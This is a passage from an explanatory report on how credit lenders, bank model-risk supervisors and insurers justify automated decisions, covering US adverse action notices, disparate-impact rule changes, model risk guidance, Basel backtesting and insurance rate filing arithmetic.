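In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which students did a simulated flight task with a computer aid that sometimes missed problems or gave bad advice. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, were less likely to be misled by the aid. A clerk who confirms a credit model's refusals has a similar job. However, the experiment did not compare answering for accuracy with answering for procedure, and none of the experiments described here involved people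 who build or approve machine learning models.

The forecasters could learn from several resolved questions a month, but a lender may wait three years to find out whether a loan was sound. Chance also plays a large part in whether any one borrower repays. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a thesis that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not improve performance on highly random tasks and sometimes made it worse. The tournament is therefore better evidence about how to judge a fraud team, which may learn within weeks whether it was right, than about how to judge the people who set a mortgage policy. When results come slowly, judging people on both procedure and results looks safer, since this did little or no harm to accuracy in the tournament and kept most of the benefit of written reasons.

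### A field study that could settle it

Experiments on accountability in real workplaces are rare. Accountability is a common recommendation for reducing discrimination, but *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) identified no earlier field experiment on whether it reduces discrimination at work. The National Academies, which advise the US government, have published a call for controlled field trials that introduce accountability in phases.

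A banking supervisor could compare accountability for procedure and for results by randomly assigning lenders to three groups for about five years. Every lender would still have to obey the law, but examiners would grade the first group on its procedures, the second on its results and the third on both. The grades would need consequences, such as determining how often a lender faces a full examination. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, the supervisor would need about 63 lenders in each. The United States has enough banks for this. A smaller country might have to assign teams within banks instead, and colleagues in different groups would probably share information.

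The supervisor could not rely on the lenders' own figures, because each group would have a different reason to make them look good. It could ask every lender to approve a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, as the online lender Monedo did, and then check the model's predictions against the repayments. It could also submit test applications with planted faults, such as a credit file whose birth date does not match the applicant's, and count how many faults each lender caught before it refused the applicant.

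## How banks justify credit decisions to customers

For half a century, US lenders have had to tell applicants why they were refused credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination in lending by sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, religion, national origin, age and several other grounds, and added the requirement to give reasons. Lenders give them in a letter called an adverse action notice. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, took over in 2011.

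The notice helps applicants correct mistakes or work on their credit. It can also deter discrimination, since a lender that has to give its reasons may find it harder to refuse people because of their race or sex. Lenders in the United States must send a notice after every refusal, while under the European rights to explanation, people generally have to ask for an explanation first.

### What the letter must contain

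A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to state its reasons for an adverse decision or tell the applicant that they have a right to request them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The lender must give the main reasons, and they must be specific. Under Regulation B, it cannot say only that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

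The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires the reasons a lender gives to "accurately describe" the factors it actually considered or scored. It sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender must name a factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repayment. If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns it down, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed.

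The lender can leave a great deal out of the notice. It need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It need not disclose the formula, the points or the cutoff. It also does not have to say how large a change would have been enough for approval, which the EU's highest court suggested as a suitable explanation of a credit profile. The notice does not guarantee that an applicant who fixes the listed problems will get a loan next time.

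If the lender used a credit report, a second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to say so and to disclose any credit score it used, along with up to four key factors that lowered the score (five if one of them is the number of recent credit checks). The applicant can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute anything wrong in it. The CFPB does not accept the credit bureau's key factors as a substitute for the lender's own reasons, since a lender may refuse someone for something that hardly affected their score. An applicant whose file lists a stranger's debt needs the lender's reasons, which suggest where to look, as well as the report, which contains the error.

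### One refusal, two main reasons

A traditional scorecard assigns points for each factor, and the lender refuses anyone whose total is too low. Suppose a stranger's credit card, which is at its limit, appears on an applicant's credit file by mistake. The applicant then appears to be using most of their available credit, so they earn only 40 points for credit use. They earn another 55 for the length of their credit history. To find the main reason for the refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with other people's.

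| Factor | This applicant | Average among those who barely passed | Shortfall | Average among all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 40 | 60 | 20 | 85 | 45 |
| Length of history | 55 | 90 | 35 | 80 | 25 |

The applicant's main problem is a short credit history when compared with people who barely passed, but credit use when compared with everyone who applied. The CFPB accepts both comparisons, and any other method that produces substantially similar results to either.

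A sensible lender would list both factors if there were only two, but a real scorecard may have a dozen or more. If the lender lists four, its choice of comparison can determine whether credit use is among them. The commentary forbids lenders to omit a principal reason, but which reasons are principal depends on the method. Newer techniques, such as Shapley values, still require the lender to choose a comparison group. On a scorecard that only adds points, the Shapley values for each group equal the shortfalls in the table.

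Both comparisons are reasonable. Comparing the applicant with people who barely passed gives a better idea of what they would need for approval. The comparison with everyone better shows what is unusual about the applicant, which in this case is the mistake. A lender could name any factor that ranks first under either method.

The example also shows that an accurate notice can fail to tell applicants whether fixing one problem would get them approved. Suppose the pass mark is 150 points, the average total for people who barely passed. The applicant has 95. If correcting the debt raised their credit use score to the overall average of 85, their total would be 140 and the lender would refuse them again. Raising only their history score to 90 would bring the total to 130.

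### Complex models and the two circulars

Subtracting averages is easy when each factor has its own points. A model made of hundreds of decision trees doesn't assign points to each factor, so the lender has to estimate which factors mattered.

In May 2022 the CFPB issued Circular 2022-03, a policy statement for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. The CFPB said that lenders using complex algorithms had the same duty to give specific reasons as any other lender, and that not understanding their own model was no excuse. In a footnote, it warned that post hoc explanations only approximate the model, that lenders must be able to check the explanations' accuracy, and that this may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

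The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warns lenders against giving vague or inaccurate reasons for credit decisions. The CFPB's sample notices include a checklist of common reasons, but a lender whose real reason isn't listed must not tick the nearest one instead. If a model refused someone because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the law. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission accused the lender CompuCredit of limiting customers' credit partly because they had used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

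In May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including Circular 2022-03. It did not include Circular 2023-03 on the list.

Lenders' legal duty stayed the same because Congress put the requirement for specific reasons in the Act itself, which the CFPB cannot repeal by withdrawing guidance. The CFPB acknowledges in its 2023 circular that circulars do not impose legal requirements. The rule against simply ticking the closest reason on a sample form also appears in the official commentary on those forms, so it would remain even if the CFPB withdrew the second circular. Applicants can sue over a faulty notice for their losses plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

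The withdrawal removed the warning about post hoc explanations, and the 2023 circular does not repeat it. A lender may find it easier to argue that an unchecked approximation is good enough. It would still have to persuade a court that its reasons accurately described the factors its model had scored. That would be difficult if an expert showed that changing the factors given as reasons made no difference to the outcome.

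### Whether the letters help anyone

There is little direct evidence on whether people who receive these notices correct more errors or get credit sooner. The best available studies are about credit reports and scores.

In a Federal Trade Commission study published in 2012, 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with a researcher's help. About a quarter found at least one potentially important error, and about 5% moved into a better risk category after the credit bureaus corrected their files. Lenders usually charge people in better categories less. But a refused applicant usually reads the refusal letter without such help, and may not order the report.

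A later experiment by Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman involved more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. Some received emails saying that they could view their credit score. These borrowers then made fewer late payments, and their scores rose slightly. This suggests that information about credit can change behaviour, though a reminder about a score is different from a list of reasons for a refusal. Some reasons are also hard to act on, such as a short credit history, which customers can usually fix only by waiting.

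A lender could test its letters cheaply. The hypothetical lender, with 20,000 refusals a year, could send half of the refused applicants the shortest lawful notice. The other half would get a notice that also said whether each factor was too high or too low, and where to find the relevant accounts in the credit report. The lender could later check credit bureau records to see who had corrected an error and who had obtained a loan elsewhere. If 2% of the first group and 2.6% of the second corrected an error, the lender would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

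### The Apple Card

The Apple Card dispute shows what can happen when customers get no useful reasons. After Jamie Heinemeier Hansson's husband complained publicly about her low credit limit in November 2019, others, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, told similar stories. The New York State Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, the card's issuer.

The Department published its findings in March 2021. It had examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that men and women with similar credit records had generally received similar results. It found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or unlawful disparate impact, but criticised the companies' customer service and lack of transparency.

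When the Department looked into individual complaints, the bank could identify the factors behind its decisions, such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. A person who uses a card on their spouse's account may have much less credit history than the spouse, but some couples had assumed that a lender would treat them alike because they shared their finances. If the customer service representative had listed such factors instead of blaming the algorithm, the couple might still have objected, but they would have had something specific to dispute.

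Regulation B may not have entitled her to those reasons. A lender generally does not have to send an adverse action notice when someone accepts an offer of less credit than they wanted. This is a serious gap, because a very low limit can be almost as unhelpful as a refusal. Reasons could also have been useful because Regulation B lets applicants ask a lender to consider accounts in a spouse's name if they can show that the accounts reflect their own creditworthiness. People are unlikely to ask if they do not know that a thin record is the problem.

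The statistics showed no unlawful discrimination by the bank, but comparing people with similar credit records does not account for how those records came about. If wives have thinner records because couples tend to put accounts in the husband's name, that disadvantage will not show up in the comparison.

### The end of the effects test

New York's inquiry looked for discriminatory results as well as discriminatory motives. From 1977 Regulation B also recognised both. Under its "effects test" (also called disparate impact), a lender could defend a policy with unequal effects by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that no less harmful policy would meet that need equally well.

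The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, removed the disparate-impact test. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but it did not change the duty to give reasons. The law firm Husch Blackwell notes in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) that the agency had never before taken the position that the Act excludes disparate impact.

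A neutral factor can still be unlawful under the amended regulation if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disfavour a protected group. If an executive chose postcodes to avoid Black applicants, the lender would be breaking the law. But a model trained on past loans may come to rely on postcodes without anyone intending it, and the regulation gives applicants no remedy for that, however large the gap in approvals. A woman who borrowed from the online platform that earned more on loans to women would now need evidence that somebody had meant to overcharge her.

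### The arguments for and against the rule

The CFPB bases its case mainly on the wording of the Act. In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that an antidiscrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits the law's purpose. Federal employment law, for example, forbids practices that "adversely affect" someone's status because of their race. The Act only forbids a lender to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and the other protected grounds. The CFPB says the Federal Reserve ignored this difference in 1977 and relied only on what congressional committees had written.

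Opponents read the same words as referring to effects. In their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, filed in a Washington court in May 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations cite *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact in employment law. In that case, the Supreme Court described neutral barriers that "discriminate on the basis of" race, and Congress used the same phrase three years later.

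The Act requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages. In their comments on the proposed rule, some consumer groups also argued that this implies some violations are unintentional. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a lender can also break the Act unintentionally by sending a faulty notice.

The committee reports are probably the best evidence for opponents of the rule. In 1976 a Senate committee wrote that courts could look at "the effects of a creditor's practices" and should use *Griggs* as a guide. Supporters reply that committee reports are not law, and that Congress had already written the ban on discrimination in 1974. But Congress re-enacted the whole Act, including the ban, in 1976, after the committee had explained how it understood the ban's wording.

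The two sides also disagree about how the test affects lending. The CFPB worries that lenders who fear lawsuits will consider race or sex to even out their results, which the Act is supposed to prevent, or will avoid useful new methods. Opponents answer that the CFPB gave no examples of lenders considering race or sex for this reason, and that intent is very hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. They seem right about automated models, since there may be no intent to find. But that does not settle what Congress enacted, and the CFPB has a respectable case there.

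### Where statistical claims survive

A decision on the rule is unlikely before 2027. The plaintiffs in the Washington case did not ask the judge to suspend the rule, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). According to the blog, the losing side will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed a second lawsuit in Boston's federal district (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

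A borrower's options depend partly on the type of loan. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that it allows disparate-impact claims. The Act does not cover ordinary personal loans or credit cards. Those borrowers can still ask a court to read the credit law differently from the CFPB, since courts have the final say on what a statute means. But that law protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A borrower might therefore persuade the court and still recover nothing for a decision made while the rule was in force.

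State law may offer more protection. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying that civil rights protections, including those in lending, remained enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has had its own disparate-impact rules since late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block them (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The association argues that the state pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

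Borrowers and states may have to bring disparate-impact cases without federal help. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August, in line with other federal agencies.

One commenter on the proposed rule expected banks to keep checking their models for unequal results anyway, because states and private parties could still sue. But two plaintiffs in the Washington case, BLDS and SolasAI, which sell this kind of analysis, say they have lost work as lenders adjust to the rule. They have to show harm to bring the case, so they have a reason to stress such losses. If they are right, though, some lenders are giving up the comparisons that could reveal a pricing error like the online platform's.

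## How banks justify their models to supervisors

A supervisor can learn little from refusal letters about whether a lender should keep using its model. Banks justify their models to supervisors through model risk management, the procedures they use to test, challenge, document and monitor models.

From 2011, US banks followed SR 11-7, joint guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). On 17 April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

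The 2026 guidance is mainly about the bank's own losses. Its definition of model risk covers only "adverse financial consequences", whereas in 2011 the Federal Reserve warned of "adverse consequences (including financial loss)" from incorrect or misused models. A lender that wrongly refuses someone a loan because of a stranger's debt loses only a little interest income, so the mistake counts as very little model risk under the new definition.

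Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed five countries' guidance on models in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, which advises financial supervisors worldwide. They found that the guidance did not explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to the customers its models affect. They also distinguished explanations of a single result, which customers want, from explanations of how a model behaves overall, which matter more to supervisors and the bank's own reviewers.

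### From inventory to documentation

Suppose the hypothetical lender belongs to a large bank and wants to replace its scorecard with a model made of hundreds of decision trees. The bank starts with an inventory of the models it uses or is developing. The inventory shows examiners which models to ask about. It can also reveal shared weaknesses, for example if the card, car loan and mortgage models all get applicants' incomes from the same vendor. The bank then judges how material each model is by its purpose and how much business depends on it, and tests the most material models most rigorously.

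Conceptual soundness means that the model's design suits its purpose. With a scorecard, a reviewer can ask for an economic reason why each factor should predict default. A model with hundreds of decision trees has no comparable theory to examine. According to the 2026 guidance, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical in such cases. The lender could therefore calculate which factors matter most across all applicants, or run the old scorecard alongside the new model and compare the results.

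These substitutes are useful but limited. If the new model refuses 2,000 people the scorecard would approve, reviewers can use the comparison to decide which files to read, but not to determine which model is right. Interpretability measures have the faults already described for post hoc explanations.

The reviewers provide what the agencies call "effective challenge", which requires expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get the model changed. Finding that nobody tested the model on students, for example, does little good if the head of lending can ignore the finding.

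Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened, such as the expected 1,200 defaults with the actual number. Before launch, the lender can test the model on borrowers whose records the developers did not use, or on loans from a later period. It should decide in advance how large an error would require it to adjust or rebuild the model. A bank that urgently needs a model can use it before reviewers have validated it, but should then consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

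The bank monitors the model for as long as it is in use. If the economy weakens or the bank starts advertising to students, it may add an "overlay", a manual adjustment such as raising every predicted risk by one percentage point. The bank also documents the design, the reviewers' recommendations and any exceptions, so that someone else can take over the model or repair it.

Justifying a model is harder when it comes from a vendor, which may refuse to share its code or data. US regulators still expect the bank to understand the model's design and check its results. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter, and treats a vendor's model as unfit for purpose if the bank using it does not fully understand it. Many firms might not meet that standard. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 UK survey in which half of the financial firms that responded said they only partly understood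 the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

### The Basel backtest

Outcomes analysis is easiest in trading, where banks get a new result every day. Banks estimate their "value at risk", a loss they should exceed on only a small share of days. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, let them use their own models to calculate capital for trading losses. It set the share at 1% and added a test that counts the days in the past 250 when the loss exceeded the estimate.

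A sound model should have 2.5 of these breaches in an average year. If each day is independent, the probability of exactly *k* breaches is:

P(*k*) = [250! / (*k*! (250 − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*)

For a sound model, the probability of a breach on any given day, *p*, is 0.01. A weak model whose estimates cover only 98% of days has a *p* of 0.02 and would average five breaches in 250 days, twice as many as a sound model.

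| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Chance for a sound model | Chance for the weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% |

A sound model therefore falls in the yellow zone in about 11% of years, while the weak model stays in the green zone in 44%. Starting the yellow zone at four breaches would cut the weak model's chance of a green result to 26%, but it would raise a sound model's chance of a yellow one to 24%. Repeating the test helps more. The weak model has less than a 4% chance of staying green for four years in a row, though a bank will probably have changed its model and its trades by then.

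The number of breaches affects how much capital the bank needs. Under the original rules, the requirement was normally at least three times the bank's average value at risk over 60 days, calculated for a ten-day holding period. A bank with an average of $100 million needed $300 million, rising to $340 million with five breaches (a multiplier of 3.4) and $400 million with ten (a multiplier of 4). In the yellow zone, the bank could try to persuade its supervisor that the breaches came from bad luck rather than a faulty model. In the red zone, the supervisor normally presumed that the model was faulty and could stop the bank from using it.

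Counting breaches ignores their size, so a loss just over the estimate counts the same as one ten times larger. Breaches also tend to cluster in a crisis, which makes the assumption that they are independent doubtful. After the pandemic hit markets in 2020, EU lawmakers allowed supervisors to disregard breaches that did not result from faults in a bank's model.

The Basel Committee completed a replacement for these capital rules in 2019. The new rules base capital on "expected shortfall", the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, so capital now depends on the size of extreme losses. They keep the 250-day count of breaches of a 99% value at risk, because expected shortfall is harder to check against daily results. The multiplier now starts at 1.5 and rises to 1.7 at five breaches and 2 at ten, the same proportional penalty as before.

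Each trading desk must also pass its own tests. A desk with more than 12 breaches of its 99% estimate in a year, or more than 30 of its 97.5% estimate, must use the regulators' standard formula instead of its model. Another test checks whether the risk model's daily profits and losses track those from the bank's own pricing systems. A desk can fail this test without any breaches if its model leaves out risks that drive its profits. The EU and the UK have postponed the new rules, and banks keep using the older version until their country switches.

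### What US regulators changed in 2026

The 2026 guidance no longer discusses value-at-risk backtesting in detail, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the new and old guidance by the law firm Orrick. The test remains in place because it is part of the capital rules. Other changes affect which models banks examine and who examines them.

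| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | $1 billion or more in assets | Over $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex methods, and no longer those based on mathematical theories alone |
| What effective challenge needs | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and standing |
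| Who validates a model | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers | Rigour matters more than where the reviewers sit in the organisation |

The new definition leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Australia's income averaging, which produced many mistaken welfare debts, was simple arithmetic, so a bank that did something similar might not have to treat it as a model. The narrower definition saves banks from validating every spreadsheet, but a simple calculation can do a lot of damage if a bank applies it to enough people.

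Dropping "incentives" from the 2011 list also seems a mistake. The experiments on accountability suggest that reviewers lean towards what they know their audience wants, and a reviewer whose bonus depends on new loans knows that the bank wants to lend more. The agencies do have a point about structure, because a separate department can still approve everything it sees.

The agencies also state that failure to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is more careful, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not result in criticism. Under a footnote in the guidance, the agencies can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management. An examiner could not fault the bank just for having no model inventory, but could object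 if a forgotten model had led it to underprice thousands of risky loans.

This changed little in law, because the same agencies had already adopted a rule in 2021 against criticising banks for departing from guidance. It may matter more in practice. Orrick reports that banks had spent heavily to follow the 2011 guidance and that examiners had applied it more rigidly than intended, especially to community banks. But not all banks wanted to drop the guidance. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) called it an effective foundation and asked for clarification on AI.

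One argument for the change is that banks also lose something when they avoid useful models. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) notes that the new guidance covers this risk as well as the risk of bad models. But supervisors may have to wait until poor procedures become unsafe before they can impose consequences. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, warning that these policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

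Most banks are too small for the guidance to be very relevant to them. If the hypothetical lender's 30,000 loans averaged $10,000, it would lend $300 million a year, so without a large parent it would fall far below the threshold. The guidance could still apply to it if it relied heavily on complex models.

### Generative AI and agents

The lender's new model would be in scope, because the guidance covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic. If the lender instead used a team of language-model agents to decide applications, the guidance would not apply to them. The agencies exclude such systems in a footnote as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leave banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. Oddly, a bank can therefore move outside the guidance by choosing a system whose decisions are harder to repeat.

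In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request was still only a plan in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and there was no sign of it by early December.

By June, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were questioning banks about their use of AI in lending and underwriting (Sexton, 2026, *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*). By October, regulators were also asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). In September, state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, received their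 own set of questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining banks' use of AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

In *Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC announced a framework for its examiners, published on 4 November. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by what could happen if it failed, how much authority the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. These criteria are a better starting point than the April guidance, which makes complexity part of the definition of a model.

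Examiners may look for a record of what an AI agent is allowed to do, which data it can use and when a person must step in. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework also suggests monitoring rare but serious failures as well as average performance, and adapting validation to systems that vary from run to run or that a vendor keeps updating. Those suggestions would suit a lender that rents a language model and cannot keep the old version after an update. The framework helps examiners ask better questions, but it creates no enforceable requirements and so gives them no new power to insist on answers.

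### Permitting models that nobody can fully explain

Most model guidance requires more of banks when a model is riskier, and complexity counts as a risk. An opaque model used for important decisions will therefore get a high risk rating, partly because people cannot understand it. The bank must then meet stricter requirements for documenting and understanding the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it "somewhat ironic" that the rules make explainability most important for models that lack it.

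There is a good reason to require explainability, since mistakes are harder to spot in a model that nobody can read. But a strict requirement could exclude an opaque model that predicts defaults much better than any readable one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would first require developers to justify the extra complexity by comparing the model with simpler ones under varied conditions. The supervisor could then grant a waiver if the opaque model was "unambiguously and significantly better" and fell only slightly short on explainability.

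The bank would have to accept safeguards in return. It might have to test the model repeatedly for stable results, have outsiders test it too, and strengthen its data controls and human oversight. An automatic "circuit breaker" could halt the model in extreme conditions. If a use could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank would also need to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

Proving that one credit model is clearly better than another may take a long time. Suppose a lender randomly assigns half of its applicants to a readable model and half to an opaque one, and approves 15,000 loans a year with each. If the true default rates are 4% for the readable model and 3.8% for the opaque one, the lender should expect 600 and 570 defaults from a year's loans. The standard error of the difference is about 34, even if the loans default independently, so the lender could easily see no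 improvement. It would need about five years of lending for the expected gap to reach two standard errors, plus the time for the last loans to be repaid or default.

The complex model may also be no better than a simpler one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite doubts in a Canadian report about whether complexity always improves predictions, and Rudin has made the same point about readable credit models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' first step is therefore valuable even if supervisors never grant a waiver, because it makes banks check whether the complex model predicts better.

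Models that set a bank's capital need more caution, since the bank can save money when its model understates risk. Some banks already use machine learning for this purpose, including Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, which uses it for credit risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing opaque models only for certain kinds of exposure, or setting a stricter output floor for them.

Once fully in force, the floor in the current Basel standards will stop a bank's risk-weighted assets (the total on which regulators base its capital requirement) from falling below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. If those formulas give $1,000 million and the bank's model gives $600 million, the floor raises the figure to $725 million. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, the bank then needs $58 million of capital instead of $48 million. An 85% floor for opaque models would raise that to $68 million.

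A stricter capital floor would limit the damage to a bank whose model was too optimistic, without requiring anyone to explain the model. It would also reduce the bank's reward for using an accurate model. It would not help an applicant whom the model had wrongly refused, so a supervisor should not accept extra capital as a substitute for accurate refusal letters.

### Britain and Canada

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its model risk principles in May 2023. They took effect a year later for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. A bank must make a named senior manager responsible for its whole model risk framework, assess itself against the principles and plan how to fix any shortcomings. The Authority counts a lack of explainability as part of a model's complexity, and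 does not exclude generative AI from the principles. It also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that affect important decisions, even if those methods are not models.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions finished its new guideline, E-23, in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 for federally regulated banks and insurers. Until then, banks remain under a guideline from 2017. E-23's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. In the 2023 draft, the Office expected reviewers to check that the people concerned could understand a model.

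From 2027, a bank that used the same language-model agents to assess loans in Toronto and New York would therefore face different expectations in each city. Its Canadian business would have to list the agents in its model inventory, rate their risk and have them validated. Examiners in New York could ask about all of these steps, but US model guidance would not call for any of them.

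## How insurers justify prices and claims decisions

Suppose 10,000 drivers with similar records make 800 claims a year, at an average cost of $5,000. Their insurer expects to pay out $4 million, or $400 per driver, but nobody can know in advance who will crash. A driver who pays $400 plus expenses and never claims has still received the year's protection they paid for. The group's record is therefore a good reason for each member's price, but it is an unsatisfying reason to give someone who was refused credit and would have repaid.

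A group's claims record can justify a customer's price only if the insurer has put the customer in the right group. Most US states let car insurers use credit information, so a stranger's debt listed by mistake on a driver's credit file can raise the driver's premium. The claims record of people with large debts does not justify charging more to a driver who has none. Many states have adopted some version of a model law from the National Council of Insurance Legislators, which requires insurers to give up to four reasons when credit information counts against a customer and to recalculate the premium once an error in that information is corrected.

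### Building a rate filing

States regulate most insurance in the US, and their laws generally prohibit rates that are "excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory". The ban on inadequate rates protects customers from an insurer that charges too little to pay its claims. Rates are unfairly discriminatory if the differences between them do not reflect differences in expected costs. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of discrimination, and many states separately forbid insurers to use race.

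To change its car insurance prices, an insurer typically does the following:

1. It collects several years of premiums and claims, and restates the old premiums at current rates.
2. It adds an estimate for claims that customers have yet to report or that it has yet to settle, and adjusts for inflation.
3. It works out how much its overall rates must change to cover claims, expenses and a reasonable profit.
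4. It estimates a factor for each characteristic it uses, such as mileage or type of vehicle.
5. It files the results with the state, along with the supporting data and the effect on existing customers.

For the third step, the standard formula is:

change = (L + F) / (1 − V − P) − 1

Each letter is a share of premium. L is the expected cost of claims, F is fixed expenses, V is expenses that rise with the premium (such as commission) and P is profit. If these are 75%, 6%, 20% and 4%, the insurer needs to raise premiums by 0.81/0.76 − 1, or about 6.6%.

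Each customer's premium is a base rate multiplied by the factors that apply. With a base rate of $800, a factor of 1.25 for the vehicle and a factor of 0.90 for low mileage, a driver pays $900.

In some states, the regulator must approve rates before an insurer charges them. In others, the insurer can charge the rates once it has filed them, and the regulator may object later. Either way, the regulator's actuaries can ask for the data behind any factor used to set the rates. Few lenders have to defend each part of a scoring formula in this way before using it.

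### How much weight to give 270 claims

Suppose an insurer has 270 claims from owners of a certain van, and their losses are 1.40 times those of ordinary drivers. Earlier experience with similar vans suggested a factor of 1.10. The insurer has to decide how much to trust the new data, which actuaries call a question of credibility.

A traditional standard gives data full weight once there are 1,082 claims. If claims are independent and follow a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare events), a count that averages *n* has a standard deviation of √*n*, or 1/√*n* of the average. The standard calls for a 90% chance that the count will fall within 5% of its expected value. In a normal distribution, 90% of results are within 1.645 standard deviations of the average, so:

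1.645/√*n* = 0.05, which gives *n* = (1.645/0.05)² ≈ 1,082

With fewer claims, the weight is the square root of the share of the standard that the insurer has reached:

Z = √(270/1,082) ≈ 0.5

The square root limits the effect of luck. At this weight, chance variation in the 270 claims moves the final factor about as much as chance variation in 1,082 claims would at full weight. The earlier figure gets the remaining weight, so the filed factor is:

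0.5 × 1.40 + 0.5 × 1.10 = 1.25

The calculation also assumes that there are enough ordinary drivers for chance to have a negligible effect on their results, and that all claims cost about the same. The second assumption is often badly wrong, since a few injury claims can cost more than hundreds of claims for dented doors. The 90% and the 5% are conventions, and other choices give very different factors.

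| Standard for full weight | Claims needed | Weight for 270 claims | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of being within 5% | 1,082 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 95% chance of being within 5% | 1,537 | 0.42 | 1.23 |
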